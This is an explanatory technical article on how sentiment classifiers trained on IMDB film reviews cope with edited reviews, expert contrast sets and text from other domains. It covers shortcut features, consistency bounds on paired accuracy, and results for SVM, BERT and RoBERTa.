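# Robustness of IMDB-trained sentiment classifiers to changed and unfamiliar vocabulary

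## Background: the IMDB task, changes in wording, and shortcuts

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding by computer whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. Researchers usually build a classifier by supervised learning, in which they fit a statistical model to texts already labelled as favourable or unfavourable. They then measure how often it correctly labels texts held back from the fitting. Film reviews suit this well because many reviewers also give a score, which supplies the label without extra work. One of the most widely used collections comes from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB). Even simple classifiers trained on it label close to nine in ten new IMDB reviews correctly. Their accuracy can fall considerably when the wording changes, and the size of the drop depends on what has changed and which words the classifiers rely on.

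### The IMDB reviews

*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced a dataset of 50,000 labelled reviews, split equally into training and test sets. Half are positive and half negative, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Reviews rated 4 or less on IMDB's ten-point star scale are labelled negative, and those rated 7 or more are labelled positive. The labelled set excludes reviews rated 5 or 6, which makes the task easier than classifying everything people post about films. The dataset also includes 50,000 unlabelled reviews of any rating.

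Maas and colleagues built the collection in reaction to an older one, the 2,000 film reviews that Pang and Lee published in 2004, which most work on the task had used. They looked up the film behind each of those reviews and found that 1,299 of the 2,000 shared a film with at least one other. For 249 of the 406 films with several reviews, all the reviews had the same label. In the standard random splits, about half of the test reviews matched a training review in both film and label, so a model could score well by memorising the names of characters. Maas and colleagues limited their collection to 30 reviews per film and used different films for training and testing. According to the README in Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, memorising terms unique to one film now brings no significant gain.

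Using different films in the training and test sets helps prevent a classifier from relying on memorized character names. It doesn't prevent reliance on directors, actors and genres, which recur across films in both sets. If reviews of horror films lean negative in the training set, they will lean negative in the test set too, so treating the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review will improve a classifier's accuracy on both.

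IMDB reviews are long by the standards of the field. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2020) dropped the longest fifth of the reviews, and the longest one left had 329 tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark).

Its size and convenience help explain why this collection became a standard resource. Stanford's page for the *Large Movie Review Dataset* describes it as substantially larger than earlier benchmarks. The test set has 25,000 reviews, so even a difference of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy amounts to 25 reviews. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes the dataset with fixed splits as a download of about 80 megabytes. *CausalSent* (2025) still draws its motivating example from it.

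### How classifiers process a review

The oldest method counts words and ignores their order. Each word $w$ in the vocabulary gets a weight $\theta_w$, the classifier adds up the weights of the words present, and a logistic function turns the sum into a probability that the review is positive:

$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \sum_w \theta_w x_w$$

where $x_w$ records whether, or how often, the word occurs. In a classifier of this kind that Wang and Culotta (2020) trained for *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, "fantastic" had a weight of 1.638 and "boring" one of −2.592. A text with one of each, and nothing else that carried weight, would sum to −0.954 and come out as positive with a probability of about 0.28.

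Support vector machines (SVMs) trained on word counts also learn one weight per word, but they choose the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes. Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs in positive and in negative reviews and multiplies the evidence together as though the words were independent. Kaushik and colleagues trained both on TF-IDF scores, which are word counts scaled down for words found in most reviews. On the full IMDB set, Maas and colleagues got about 88% from an SVM on plain word counts, and their own more elaborate word representations raised this only to 88.89%. These models cannot represent which word a "not" belongs to, and they have no weight for a word that never occurred in training.

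Recurrent networks process the tokens in order and carry a running summary from one to the next. The most common type is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), often run over the text in both directions. Word order can therefore affect the prediction, but unfamiliar words remain a problem. For their LSTM, Kaushik and colleagues cut reviews off at 300 tokens and replaced every token outside the 20,000 most frequent with a single placeholder, so two rare adjectives with opposite meanings became the same input.

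BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, networks in which the representation of each token depends on all the others. Their developers first trained them to fill in hidden words in large amounts of general text. A user then fine-tunes them by training them briefly on labelled reviews. They split an unfamiliar word into fragments instead of discarding it, and they begin fine-tuning with much information about which words resemble each other. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on IMDB scored 95.5% on the IMDB test set in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021). Even after the general training, fine-tuning still rewards a model for using any word that helps to separate the labels, whether or not the word has anything to do with opinion.

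A user can fine-tune a large language model on IMDB, in which case the remarks about BERT apply, or prompt it by describing the task and asking for a label. A prompted model has not been fine-tuned on IMDB labels, so it has had less opportunity to learn patterns specific to that dataset. But its general training text may well include the IMDB reviews, which have been on the open web since 2011, and this makes a high score on them harder to interpret.

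### What a shift is

In-distribution accuracy is the share of held-out reviews from the same source as the training reviews that a classifier labels correctly. Test text is out-of-distribution, or shifted, when a different process produced it, so that word frequencies differ from those in the training reviews or words are associated with different labels.

In-distribution accuracy doesn't show which rule a classifier has learned. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network could solve this task by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules score equally well on test pictures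 made in the same way. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, which showed that it had been using location. Accuracy on the IMDB test set has the same limitation, because the test reviews were collected in the same way as the training reviews.

Vocabulary shift is a change in which words occur, or in which words go with which label, between training and test text. The change in which words occur is easy to measure. Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, take the content words of a test text (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and interjections) and compute how improbable they are on average given their frequencies in the training data:

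$$\text{drift}(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{w \in x} \log P_{\text{train}}(w)$$

A text full of "plot" and "actor" would score low against IMDB, and one full of "noodles" and "waiter" would score high. Meaning does not enter into it: Chang and colleagues point out that "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic" are far apart by this measure. Nor do the labels. If the next hundred reviews used exactly the vocabulary of the old ones but "Spielberg" now went with complaints, the drift score would not move, and this second sort of vocabulary shift is the one that catches out a classifier leaning on the name. (Words can also change their sense from one source to another. "Sick" is praise in some places and a diagnosis in others, which Chang and colleagues count separately, as semantic drift.)

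*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* divides features differently, into background features, which are independent of the label, and semantic features, which are not. Between IMDB and the book site GoodReads, the background word "movie" becomes "book", while the semantic words "best" and "beautifully" stay the same. The distinction is helpful, but it assumes an independence that real training sets break. Problems arise when a background word happens to correlate with one label in the training reviews.

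### Three ways to change a review

Take an invented review and the three changes that a tester can make to it.

| Change | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | We watched this horror film on a wet Sunday. The acting was superb and the ending was clever. | Positive |
| Edit that reverses the sentiment | We watched this horror film on a wet Sunday. The acting was wooden and the ending was silly. | Negative |
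| Substitution that keeps the sentiment | We watched this horror movie on a wet Sunday. The acting was excellent and the ending was clever. | Positive |
| Move to another kind of text | We came here on a wet Sunday. The noodles were superb and the waiter was quick. | Positive |

When an edit reverses the sentiment, a correct classifier changes its label. Sixteen of the eighteen words are unchanged, including "horror", so a classifier that relies on that word would keep the same label. It may still label the edited version correctly by accident if it also labelled the original negative, so the tester needs both labels. Crowd workers made edits of this sort to produce the revised reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, and experts write contrast sets on the same principle.

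A substitution that preserves the sentiment should not change the label, but it can be difficult for the tester to be sure that the sentiment is the same. Replacing "superb" with "excellent" preserves it, while "decent" is too weak. A misspelling such as "supurb" is safer because a human reader still understands the word, but a word-count model that never saw the misspelling in training loses the strong evidence that "superb" provided. A substitution can also replace a word that has no bearing on the sentiment. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives the example of changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and uses the term counterfactual invariance for the requirement that a predictor's output stay the same under any such change.

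Testing a classifier on another kind of text, such as restaurant reviews, is less controlled than changing the wording of a film review. Each restaurant review is a new text with its own correct label, so we can compare only average accuracy, and the classifier should be about as accurate on restaurant reviews as on film reviews. The two sets of texts will differ in length, vocabulary and how they were labelled. The difference in subject matter is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. The RoBERTa model that scored 95.5% on IMDB scored 95.4% on Yelp's reviews of businesses, but 89.2% on SST-2, which consists of short extracts from film reviews.

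### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a word or pattern that goes with a label in the training reviews but does not express the sentiment. Many papers call it a spurious feature. *C2L* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "This Spielberg film was wonderful", which it credits to Wang and Culotta. Both "Spielberg" and "wonderful" may predict a positive label, since many reviews of Steven Spielberg's films are favourable, but only "wonderful" expresses the opinion, so "Spielberg" is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues instead use "shortcut" for a whole decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under changed conditions, and they call the cue it relies on a shortcut feature.

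The distinction is causal. Replacing "wonderful" with "bad" changes the correct label, but replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name does not. The name and the label are associated only through a common cause, such as which films people chose to review or which reviews somebody collected. Kaushik and colleagues call such an association spurious because intervening on the feature would not affect whether the label applies. Using it helps a classifier as long as the association holds. But Wang and Culotta (2020) remark in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* that if Spielberg makes a bad film, the classifier may read the complaints as praise.

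Shortcuts are not rare curiosities either. Wang and Culotta fitted a word-count classifier to film-review sentences, picked out the words with large weights, and had people mark whether each would help to determine the label if all else were equal. They counted 90 spurious words against 174 genuine ones. "Seagal", after the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, pulled harder towards the negative label than "failure" did. (They call this dataset IMDB, but it is a set of 10,662 single sentences from Pang and Lee, not the collection of Maas and colleagues. Anyone comparing results across papers should check which one is meant.)

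Negation is where the vocabulary of the field gets muddled. "Not" may go with negative reviews, and plenty of positive reviews contain it, so some papers call it spurious as well. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses an argument on which every simple correlation between an input feature and a label is spurious, which would put "wonderful" and "Spielberg" on the same footing. That is not much help to someone who has to decide what a classifier ought to do. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, do better by asking two questions about a word $w$ in a context $c$ (the rest of the text) and a label $y$. How likely is the label to change if some other fitting word takes its place? And how likely is a text with a different label to acquire the label $y$ if the word goes in? They call the answers the probability of necessity and the probability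 of sufficiency:

$$PN = \Pr\big(L_{\text{out}} \neq y \;\big|\; c \text{ contains } w \text{ and the label is } y\big)$$

$$PS = \Pr\big(L_{\text{in}} = y \;\big|\; c \text{ lacks } w \text{ and the label is not } y\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{out}}$ is the label the text would have if another fitting word replaced $w$, and $L_{\text{in}}$ is the label it would have if $w$ were inserted. A film title such as "Titanic" has necessity and sufficiency of about zero, so it is a shortcut in the sense used here, and a correct classifier should ignore it. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency: removing it from "not good" flips the label, but inserting it at random into a favourable review often changes nothing. A correct classifier has to use "not" together with the words around it, so "not" is not a shortcut, and a test that replaces it with "also" should not count a changed prediction as an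 error. Joshi and colleagues ran their experiments on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the distinction also applies to reviews.

Context can still change how a word should be classified. Joshi and colleagues note that in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", only the title conveys the judgement. *CausalSent* reports that the presence of "love" in an IMDB review goes with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label, but the word is a shortcut only when it describes the plot ("a love story") rather than the reviewer's opinion ("I love this film"). Scores written into the text are harder to classify. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) lists expressions such as "4 out of 10" as spurious correlations in IMDB. Yet when Kaushik and colleagues asked people to reverse the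 sentiment of reviews, one of their edits was to change 3 stars to 8. By the causal test, a written score is about as direct an expression of sentiment as a reviewer can give. The reasonable objection is that a classifier that depends on such scores will have no basis for classifying a text without one.

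## Testing on reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

To reverse a review's sentiment, an editor can change a written score, but usually has to change the wording of the opinion as well. The two standard sets of sentiment-reversed IMDB reviews start from the same 488 test reviews. Crowd workers edited one set and researchers edited the other. A drop in a classifier's accuracy on these sets is harder to interpret than to measure, because an edited review can differ from an ordinary one in more than its label.

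### How crowd workers revised the reviews

Kaushik and colleagues started from the 25,000 reviews in IMDB's training half. They dropped the longest fifth and randomly drew 2,500 reviews, half positive and half negative, from the remaining 20,000. They hired editors through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and admitted only US residents with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 97%. They gave each editor a review and the opposite label, with instructions to make the text fit the new label, keep it coherent, and change nothing unnecessarily. Editors were paid $0.65 per revision, which took about five minutes in the pilot runs.

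Two editors separately revised each review. Kaushik and colleagues read all the revisions over four weeks and rejected about 2% of them because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Neither revision passed for 60 reviews, which left 2,440. They kept one revision of each at random and split the pairs of originals and revisions into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) reuse these data in *SALAD*, a work on training methods, and count 245 positive and 243 negative reviews among the test originals, with the numbers reversed for the revisions. Kaushik and colleagues had a separate group of workers check the new labels in the language-inference part of their study but not for the film reviews, so the film-review labels rest on the editor's intention and the researchers' own reading.

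All 488 test reviews come from the half of IMDB normally used for training, so a classifier fitted to all 25,000 reviews in that half has been trained on the originals with their labels. This tends to raise its score on the originals and could lower its score on the revisions, which repeat most of the same text under the opposite label. Kaushik and colleagues seem to have avoided the problem in their own larger experiment, which used 19,000 reviews, close to the 19,267 left after removing 733 validation and test reviews from 20,000. Checking a downloaded model's training data before testing it would show whether it has this overlap.

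One of the shorter originals reads, "Long, boring, blasphemous. Never have I been so glad to see ending credits roll." The crowd worker changed three of its fourteen words: "Long, fascinating, soulful. Never have I been so sad to see ending credits roll."

Kaushik and colleagues sorted the edits into eight kinds. Editors replaced modifiers, inserted new ones, or inserted whole phrases. For example, one editor added "(or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" after a remark that a film had hardly any action. Editors also weakened praise with qualifiers such as "only slightly" and recast facts as hopes, changing the world of Atlantis from "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic". Some suggested sarcasm by putting quotation marks around words like "deep". Others shifted the perspective, for instance from how much of a story fails to make sense to how much of it does, or changed the ratings.

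Two people editing the same review seldom changed the same places. Kaushik and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of positions both editors changed by the number that at least one changed. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens, 16.2% for the longest ones and 25.5% overall. There are many ways to reverse the sentiment of a long review, but the test set includes only one revision of each original, so a classifier that fails on that revision might have passed on the discarded one.

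The revisions introduce few new words. Bae and colleagues report a 92.68% overlap in wording between the revised and the original training reviews. The drift score described earlier would show little change, because the revisions almost entirely change which words go with which label.

### Accuracy on the original and revised reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers on the 1,707 unedited training reviews and tested each on the 488 originals and their 488 revisions. They then repeated the experiment with 19,000 unedited reviews. The classifier listed as ELMo is an LSTM that takes its word representations from a network already trained on general text. All figures are percentages of correct labels.

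| Classifier | Original, trained on 1,707 | Revised, trained on 1,707 | Original, trained on 19,000 | Revised, trained on 19,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.8 | 60.9 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 | 47.3 | 84.3 | 42.8 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 86.3 | 68.0 |
| ELMo | 81.9 | 66.7 | 86.5 | 64.3 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

Kaushik and colleagues describe the SVM's 51% accuracy as the level of random guessing, which is numerically correct but a little misleading. If the edits had no effect on the SVM's output, it would give both versions of every review the same label. It would then be wrong on the revision exactly when it was right on the original, and would score 20%. An SVM that scores 51% is therefore responding to many of the edits, but not strongly enough to keep the accuracy it had on the originals.

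Increasing the training set elevenfold, from 1,707 reviews to 19,000, raised accuracy on the revised reviews by 6.1 percentage points for BERT, 9.9 for the SVM and 12.3 for the Bi-LSTM, but lowered it by 2.4 points for ELMo and 4.5 for naive Bayes. The gap in accuracy between original and revised reviews hardly changed for BERT (from 5.2 points to 4.9) or the SVM (from 29.0 to 26.9), and it grew for naive Bayes (from 27.6 to 41.5). Although BERT's gap narrowed, the ratio of its errors on the revised reviews to its errors on the originals rose slightly, from 1.4 to 1.7.

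This is roughly what one should expect, because more reviews from the same source give a better estimate of how each word correlates with the labels in that source. That helps with opinion words too rare to get a reliable weight from a small sample ("soulful" may be one). It doesn't help with "horror", because horror films really are associated with negative reviews in IMDB, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that association more precise. Naive Bayes is probably affected most because it assumes words are independent, so the combined weight of a hundred unedited words can exceed that of a handful of edited ones. Kaushik and colleagues did not test that explanation.

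They also suggest, tentatively, that BERT does so much better than the rest because its general training exposed it to a larger body of text in which the associations peculiar to film reviews may not have held. The table fits this, since on the revised set BERT trained on 1,707 reviews beats every other classifier trained on 19,000. But ELMo also had general training, and it did worse when trained on more reviews, so general training cannot be the whole explanation.

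### Scoring the pairs together

Average accuracies leave out a useful property of edited reviews, which is that they come in pairs. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both members correctly. Write $a$ for the accuracy on originals, $b$ for the accuracy on edited reviews and $c$ for consistency. If the two sorts of error never fall in the same pair, they spoil as many pairs as they can. If they coincide as far as possible, they spoil as few as they can. So

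$$\max(0,\; a+b-1)\;\le\; c\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

BERT trained on 1,707 reviews was 87.4% accurate on the original reviews and 82.2% accurate on the edited ones, so its consistency, the share of pairs in which it classified both reviews correctly, could be anywhere from 69.6% to 82.2%. The SVM's accuracies were 80.0% and 51.0%, so its consistency could be anywhere from 31.0% to 51.0%. Kaushik and colleagues report only the averages, and narrowing these ranges requires matching the individual predictions for each pair.

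A classifier would fail in different ways at the two ends of its range. The correct labels in a pair are always opposite, so a classifier that gets exactly one right has given both reviews the same label. The share of such pairs is $a+b-2c$. At the bottom of BERT's range, this share would be 30.4%, and BERT would never get both labels wrong. At the top, the share would be only 5.2%, but BERT would get both labels wrong in another 12.6% of pairs, changing its label in response to the edit but in the wrong direction.

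A classifier gives both versions the same label when it relies on text the editor didn't change, or when it fails to detect the edit. Reliance on unchanged words does not easily explain a label that changes in the wrong direction. For those pairs, a tester should first check for a mislabelled review, or for an original so ironic that the classifier predicted the opposite sentiment.

A classifier can also be unreliable on pairs even if its accuracy doesn't drop from originals to revisions. If it scores 85% on both, its consistency can still be as low as 70%, in which case it gives the same label to both versions of three in every ten reviews. Average accuracies are sometimes enough to settle a comparison, or nearly so. BERT trained on 19,000 reviews must have a consistency between 81.5% and 88.3%, which barely overlaps with the range for training on 1,707 reviews, so the additional data almost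 certainly improved consistency.

### The expert contrast set

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, did report consistency. They edited test examples from ten datasets, including IMDB, most of them in language processing. A crude rule can score well on a test set collected in the same way as the training set, because both have the same gaps. Filling every gap is impossible, so they proposed adding variants of individual test examples. Experts make small changes to an example, usually changing its correct label, and the classifier passes only if it is right on the example and every variant. For IMDB there is one variant per review, so this is the same measure as above.

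Gardner and colleagues reused the 488 test reviews and 100 of the validation reviews from Kaushik and colleagues to compare expert edits with crowd edits. Three annotators spent about 70 hours writing and checking the new versions, or roughly seven minutes for each. They followed rules similar to those given to the crowd workers, but also had to keep each review factually consistent. They did not look at a classifier's predictions, since edits chosen because one model fails on them would be of little use for testing other models. Gardner and colleagues also argue against giving the job to crowd workers, because the people who know a dataset best understand what it is supposed to test and find this difficult to convey to others.

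In one example, a reviewer with high hopes was "extremely tolerant", sat through the entire film and felt "quite sick by the end". The positive version changes "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy". It keeps the remark that the newspaper had given the film a bad review and the phrase about sitting through the entire film. A human reader has no difficulty with the result, but a classifier has to weigh two positive words against two phrases that usually accompany complaints.

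BERT labelled 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the expert edits correctly, with a consistency of 77.8%. Gardner and colleagues took the model setup and training data from Kaushik and colleagues and, judging by the score on the originals, appear to have used the version trained on 19,000 reviews. If so, the same kind of classifier loses about five points on the crowd's edits and nearly ten on the experts'. The inequality above puts the minimum possible consistency at 78.0%. The reported value is lower by one review in 488, presumably because of rounding. BERT's consistency is therefore about as low as its two accuracies allow. It mislabelled both versions in hardly any of the pairs, and gave both versions the same label in a little over a fifth of them.

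Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) compared the two sets more cleanly in *NeuroCounterfactuals* by scoring the same models on both. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 8,173 single sentences from a version of the IMDB sample in which Wang and Culotta had cut up the reviews. Over 30 training runs with different random seeds, average accuracy was 93.22% on the original reviews, 92.07% on the crowd's revisions (1.2 points lower) and 86.85% on the expert contrast set (6.4 points lower). Results also varied more from run to run on the edited sets, with standard deviations of about one point against 0.4 for the originals. A single training run could therefore easily show no drop on the crowd's revisions, or a drop twice the average.

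Howard and colleagues do not say why the experts' edits are harder for the model. Perhaps the researchers, who knew how classifiers fail, left in more evidence against the new label. A classifier that scores well on the crowd-made set may score lower on the contrast set, so a tester should use both.

The IMDB results were good compared with those for the other nine datasets. A grammatical parser that Gardner and colleagues tested on one of those had a consistency of 17.3%, although they warn against directly comparing datasets that differ in size, model and design.

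### Whether the edited reviews are simply harder

Editing the reviews did not make them appreciably harder for people to classify. Gardner and colleagues had researchers on the project label at least 100 original reviews and their edited versions, using only edits the labellers had not written. They were right on 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edited versions. BERT is level with them on the originals but nearly ten points behind on the edited versions. The researchers knew what the edits were for, which may have helped them a little, but it would have to have helped a great deal to account for that gap.

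There is no such human score for the crowd-made revisions, so the best evidence of their difficulty comes from the classifiers. When Kaushik and colleagues trained an SVM on the revised training reviews, it labelled 91.2% of the revised test reviews correctly, compared with 80.0% for an SVM trained and tested on the originals. An SVM that only adds up word weights cannot recognize irony, so most of the revisions must contain plain verbal evidence of their label. Some of that evidence may be a reversed shortcut, such as treating "horror" as a sign of praise, since the SVM trained on revisions labelled only 58.3% of the originals correctly. Still, the revised reviews are not intrinsically hard to classify.

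A Naive Bayes classifier trained on 19,000 reviews scored 42.8% on the revisions. Half of the 488 revisions are positive, so if they were simply too hard to classify, it would have scored about 50%. The seven-point shortfall is too large to attribute to chance, so something must be leading the classifier to predict the original labels. That must be the text the editors left unchanged, since the revisions have nothing else in common with the original reviews.

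None of this rules out that particular edits are hard to process, and here the objection has some force. Take a classifier that adds up word weights. Write $e$ for the total weight of the words in the passage to be edited, $e'$ for their total after the edit, and $u$ for the total of all the untouched words. If the original is positive, the classifier gets both versions right only when

$$e+u>0 \quad\text{and}\quad e'+u<0$$

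so $u$ has to lie between $-e$ and $-e'$. Suppose an editor replaces "fantastic" with "boring", and use the weights of 1.638 and −2.592 given earlier. Then $u$ must lie between −1.638 and 2.592. If the untouched words add up to 3, the revised review scores 0.408 and still comes out as positive. That is the failure the test is meant to find: the rest of the review outweighs the opinion. Now suppose the editor writes "supposed to be fantastic" instead. Unless "supposed" happens to carry a negative weight, $e'$ is about the same as $e$, and no value of $u$ will do. The classifier fails because it has no means of representing what "supposed to be" does to "fantastic". It would fail in the same way if it had never learned a single shortcut.

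The words that editors left unchanged sometimes include real opinion as well as shortcuts. *CORE* (2022), which describes a method for generating edited reviews automatically, gives the average length of an IMDB review as 233 words and notes that several of its sentences usually describe plot or cast without expressing sentiment. Editors changed a few sentences and left the rest. In the review with hardly any action, the revised version still calls the ending shocking, which was a compliment in context. A classifier that gives weight to this is responding to real sentiment, even if it mislabels the review as a whole.

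Sorting the test edits by type would partly separate these cases. Gardner and colleagues recommend that editors record the type of each edit as they make it, and they did so for some of their other datasets. On one about the order of events, the model was right on 66.5% of the edits that changed the order in which events were mentioned and on 60.0% of those that changed a word such as "before". Neither they nor Kaushik and colleagues break down the IMDB results this way. A careful reader could sort the 488 edits in a day or two and see whether a classifier's errors are concentrated in the hedged and sarcastic revisions or spread across the plain ones too.

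The revised reviews may also differ from the originals in style. When Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two apart, BERT was right 77.3% of the time, naive Bayes 69.2% and the SVM 67.4%, where guessing would give 50%. They ran this check because a model trained on a mixture of both might learn to recognise the revisions and treat them separately. If the revisions are recognisable, they differ from ordinary reviews in some way besides having the opposite label, and that difference could also explain part of the drop in testing.

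Clumsy wording is one possible source of oddness in the edited reviews. Howard and colleagues point to a minimally edited review that praises a film for its "loose collection of intelligible analogies", which is not how enthusiastic reviewers write. The other possible source is a mismatch between tone and content, such as warm adjectives in a review whose remaining vocabulary is typical of complaints. Editors cannot avoid this mismatch, because the edits are meant to break the usual association between content and opinion. The 77.3% figure doesn't separate the two sources. A better check would have editors make an equal number of changes to each review without altering its sentiment. If accuracy held up on those reviews and fell on the reversed ones, clumsiness could not be the cause. Neither dataset includes such a control.

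A drop in accuracy on human-edited reviews is good evidence that a classifier misses changes in meaning that people catch. It is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on shortcuts, because it can also miss a change by misinterpreting the edit. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking at which words drive the predictions. Good performance on the edited reviews is even weaker evidence that the classifier's rule is right. Gardner and colleagues stress that a contrast set can reveal that the rule is wrong near a test example but can never confirm that it is right, since the annotators wrote only one of a great many possible variants.

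### Results for newer models

Larger pretrained models have since closed most of the accuracy gap between the original reviews and the crowd-made revisions. Bae and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the same 1,707 original reviews. Averaged over three seeds, it scored 94.13% on the original test reviews and 92.28% on the revised ones. This is a drop of 1.9 points, compared with 5.2 for BERT and 29 for the SVM after training on the same reviews.

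RoBERTa-large can still fail on edited text. Bae and colleagues ran the same procedure on statements labelled as sexist or not, with a test set in which crowd workers had edited sexist statements to remove the sexism. Accuracy fell from 92.69% to 49.23%. Large amounts of general training evidently help more with classifying opinions about films than with detecting sexism.

How the model is fine-tuned also affects its accuracy on revised reviews. Bae and colleagues trained another RoBERTa-large with an additional objective that pulls the internal representations of same-label reviews together. It scored 93.85% on the original test reviews and 88.11% on the revised ones. Its accuracy differed from the standard model's by only 0.3 points on the original reviews but by over four points on the revised ones, so comparing the two models only on in-distribution accuracy would miss the larger difference.

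Different limits on text length could affect such comparisons. Bae and colleagues cut each text off at 256 tokens, while Kaushik and colleagues allowed BERT 350, and the longest reviews in the set run to 329. If an editor's changes all come after the cut, the classifier receives two identical inputs with opposite correct labels and must get one wrong. The tester should set the limit above the length of the longest review, counted in the model's own tokens.

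In *CoBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) report that their BERT-base model scored 91.5% on the IMDB test set but 52.3% on the revised test reviews, which is thirty points below the weakest BERT result in Kaushik and colleagues. They take this as a sign of vulnerability to spurious correlations and do not comment on the discrepancy. If they trained on the whole official training half, their model had seen the originals of these reviews with the opposite labels. That might explain part of the discrepancy, but it seems unlikely to explain all thirty points. Until somebody explains or reproduces the number, it should not serve as a baseline, especially for claims about how much a new training method helps.

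There seems to be no comparable result from 2025 or 2026 for the expert contrast set, so the most recent baseline is the 86.85% of Howard and colleagues. There also seems to be no published accuracy from those years for a prompted language model on either set of human edits. Recent work has instead used such models to edit the reviews. *iFlip* (2026) used three open models, with 7, 32 and 70 billion parameters, to write reversed versions of IMDB reviews. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a prompted model first labels a review as positive or negative. It is then given its own label and asked to make the smallest edit that would lead the classifier to predict the opposite.

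Edits of this kind may help to explain a model's decisions, but they are a poor replacement for the human-edited sets. When the same model writes the edit and labels the result, the same weakness can affect both steps. The edits may also fail to reverse the sentiment. Howard and colleagues read a random sample of 50 edits from their own generator, built on the much older GPT-2, and found that only about half did. Current models very likely do better, but a person still has to check the labels before using the edits as a test.

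Automatic edits can also change too many words. Bae and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, reverse the review that begins "Long, boring, blasphemous". Along with the words that express the opinion, it changed "long", "never" and "ending" to "short", "always" and "beginning". The crowd worker had kept all three. Keeping "never" in a favourable review can expose a classifier that has learned to associate the word with complaints, and the automatic version loses this test by removing it.

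Anyone who needs a figure for a prompted model will therefore have to measure it. The model should label the two reviews in each pair in separate conversations, with the same prompt, so that it cannot infer one label from the other. Both human-edited sets have been public since 2020 and may be in the training text of current models, labels included, so it is worth adding a few dozen newly edited reviews of films released after the model's training data ends.

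## Testing on other reviews and on tweets

A classifier trained on IMDB may have to label restaurant reviews or tweets. Unlike revised reviews and contrast sets, these texts mostly don't use the vocabulary of film reviewing. A tester can compare only average accuracies on them, and then has to work out how much of any drop comes from the vocabulary.

### The usual test sets

Researchers often test IMDB-trained classifiers on four other sources. SST-2 consists of single sentences from critics' film reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. The Yelp data contains users' reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and the Amazon data contains customers' reviews of products. SemEval-2017 is a collection of tweets used in a research competition. Yuan, Chen and colleagues measured the average lengths below while choosing texts for a benchmark called BOSS (*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness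 in NLP*, 2023).

| Source | Average length in words | Who supplied the label | Neutral items |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 229 | The reviewer, as a score | Reviews rated 5 or 6 out of 10, left out |
| Yelp | 132 | The reviewer, as stars | Three-star reviews |
| Amazon | 55 | The reviewer, as stars | Three-star reviews |
| SemEval-2017 | 20 | People who read the tweet | A separate neutral label |
| SST | 19 | People who read the sentence | Middle scores, which SST-2 leaves out |

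An IMDB score is the reviewer's rating of the film, and much of the text may express the opposite sentiment, whereas an SST label records how a reader judged a single sentence. An IMDB review is also about twelve times as long as an SST sentence and usually contains several expressions of opinion, so missing one does little harm, but a tweet may contain only one.

An IMDB-trained classifier can only label a text positive or negative, so the tester has to decide what to do with neutral texts. Yuan and colleagues kept them. They treated Amazon reviews with one, three and five stars as negative, neutral and positive, discarded those with two or four, and balanced the classes. On a test set built this way, an IMDB-trained classifier would get every neutral review wrong and could score at most 66.7%, so they ruled IMDB out as a training set. Li, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust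 Classifiers in Sentiment Analysis*, instead dropped the middle one of SST's five scores and kept the mildly positive and mildly negative sentences. Mild cases are harder to classify than extreme ones, so accuracies from the two procedures are not comparable.

Some words in these sources, such as the names of dishes, appliance parts and Twitter abbreviations, will be rare or absent in film reviews. Others are familiar but change their sentiment, as "predictable" does when it describes an oven instead of a plot. Kaushik and colleagues list words their linear classifiers weighted heavily, some of which would cause trouble elsewhere. "Minutes" counted towards a negative label, perhaps because people complain about the minutes a film wasted, and it would also count against a restaurant that served the food in five minutes. "Works" counted towards a positive label, which is a shortcut in a film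 review, where the word may express no opinion ("one of his early works"), but in a toaster review it is close to the whole verdict.

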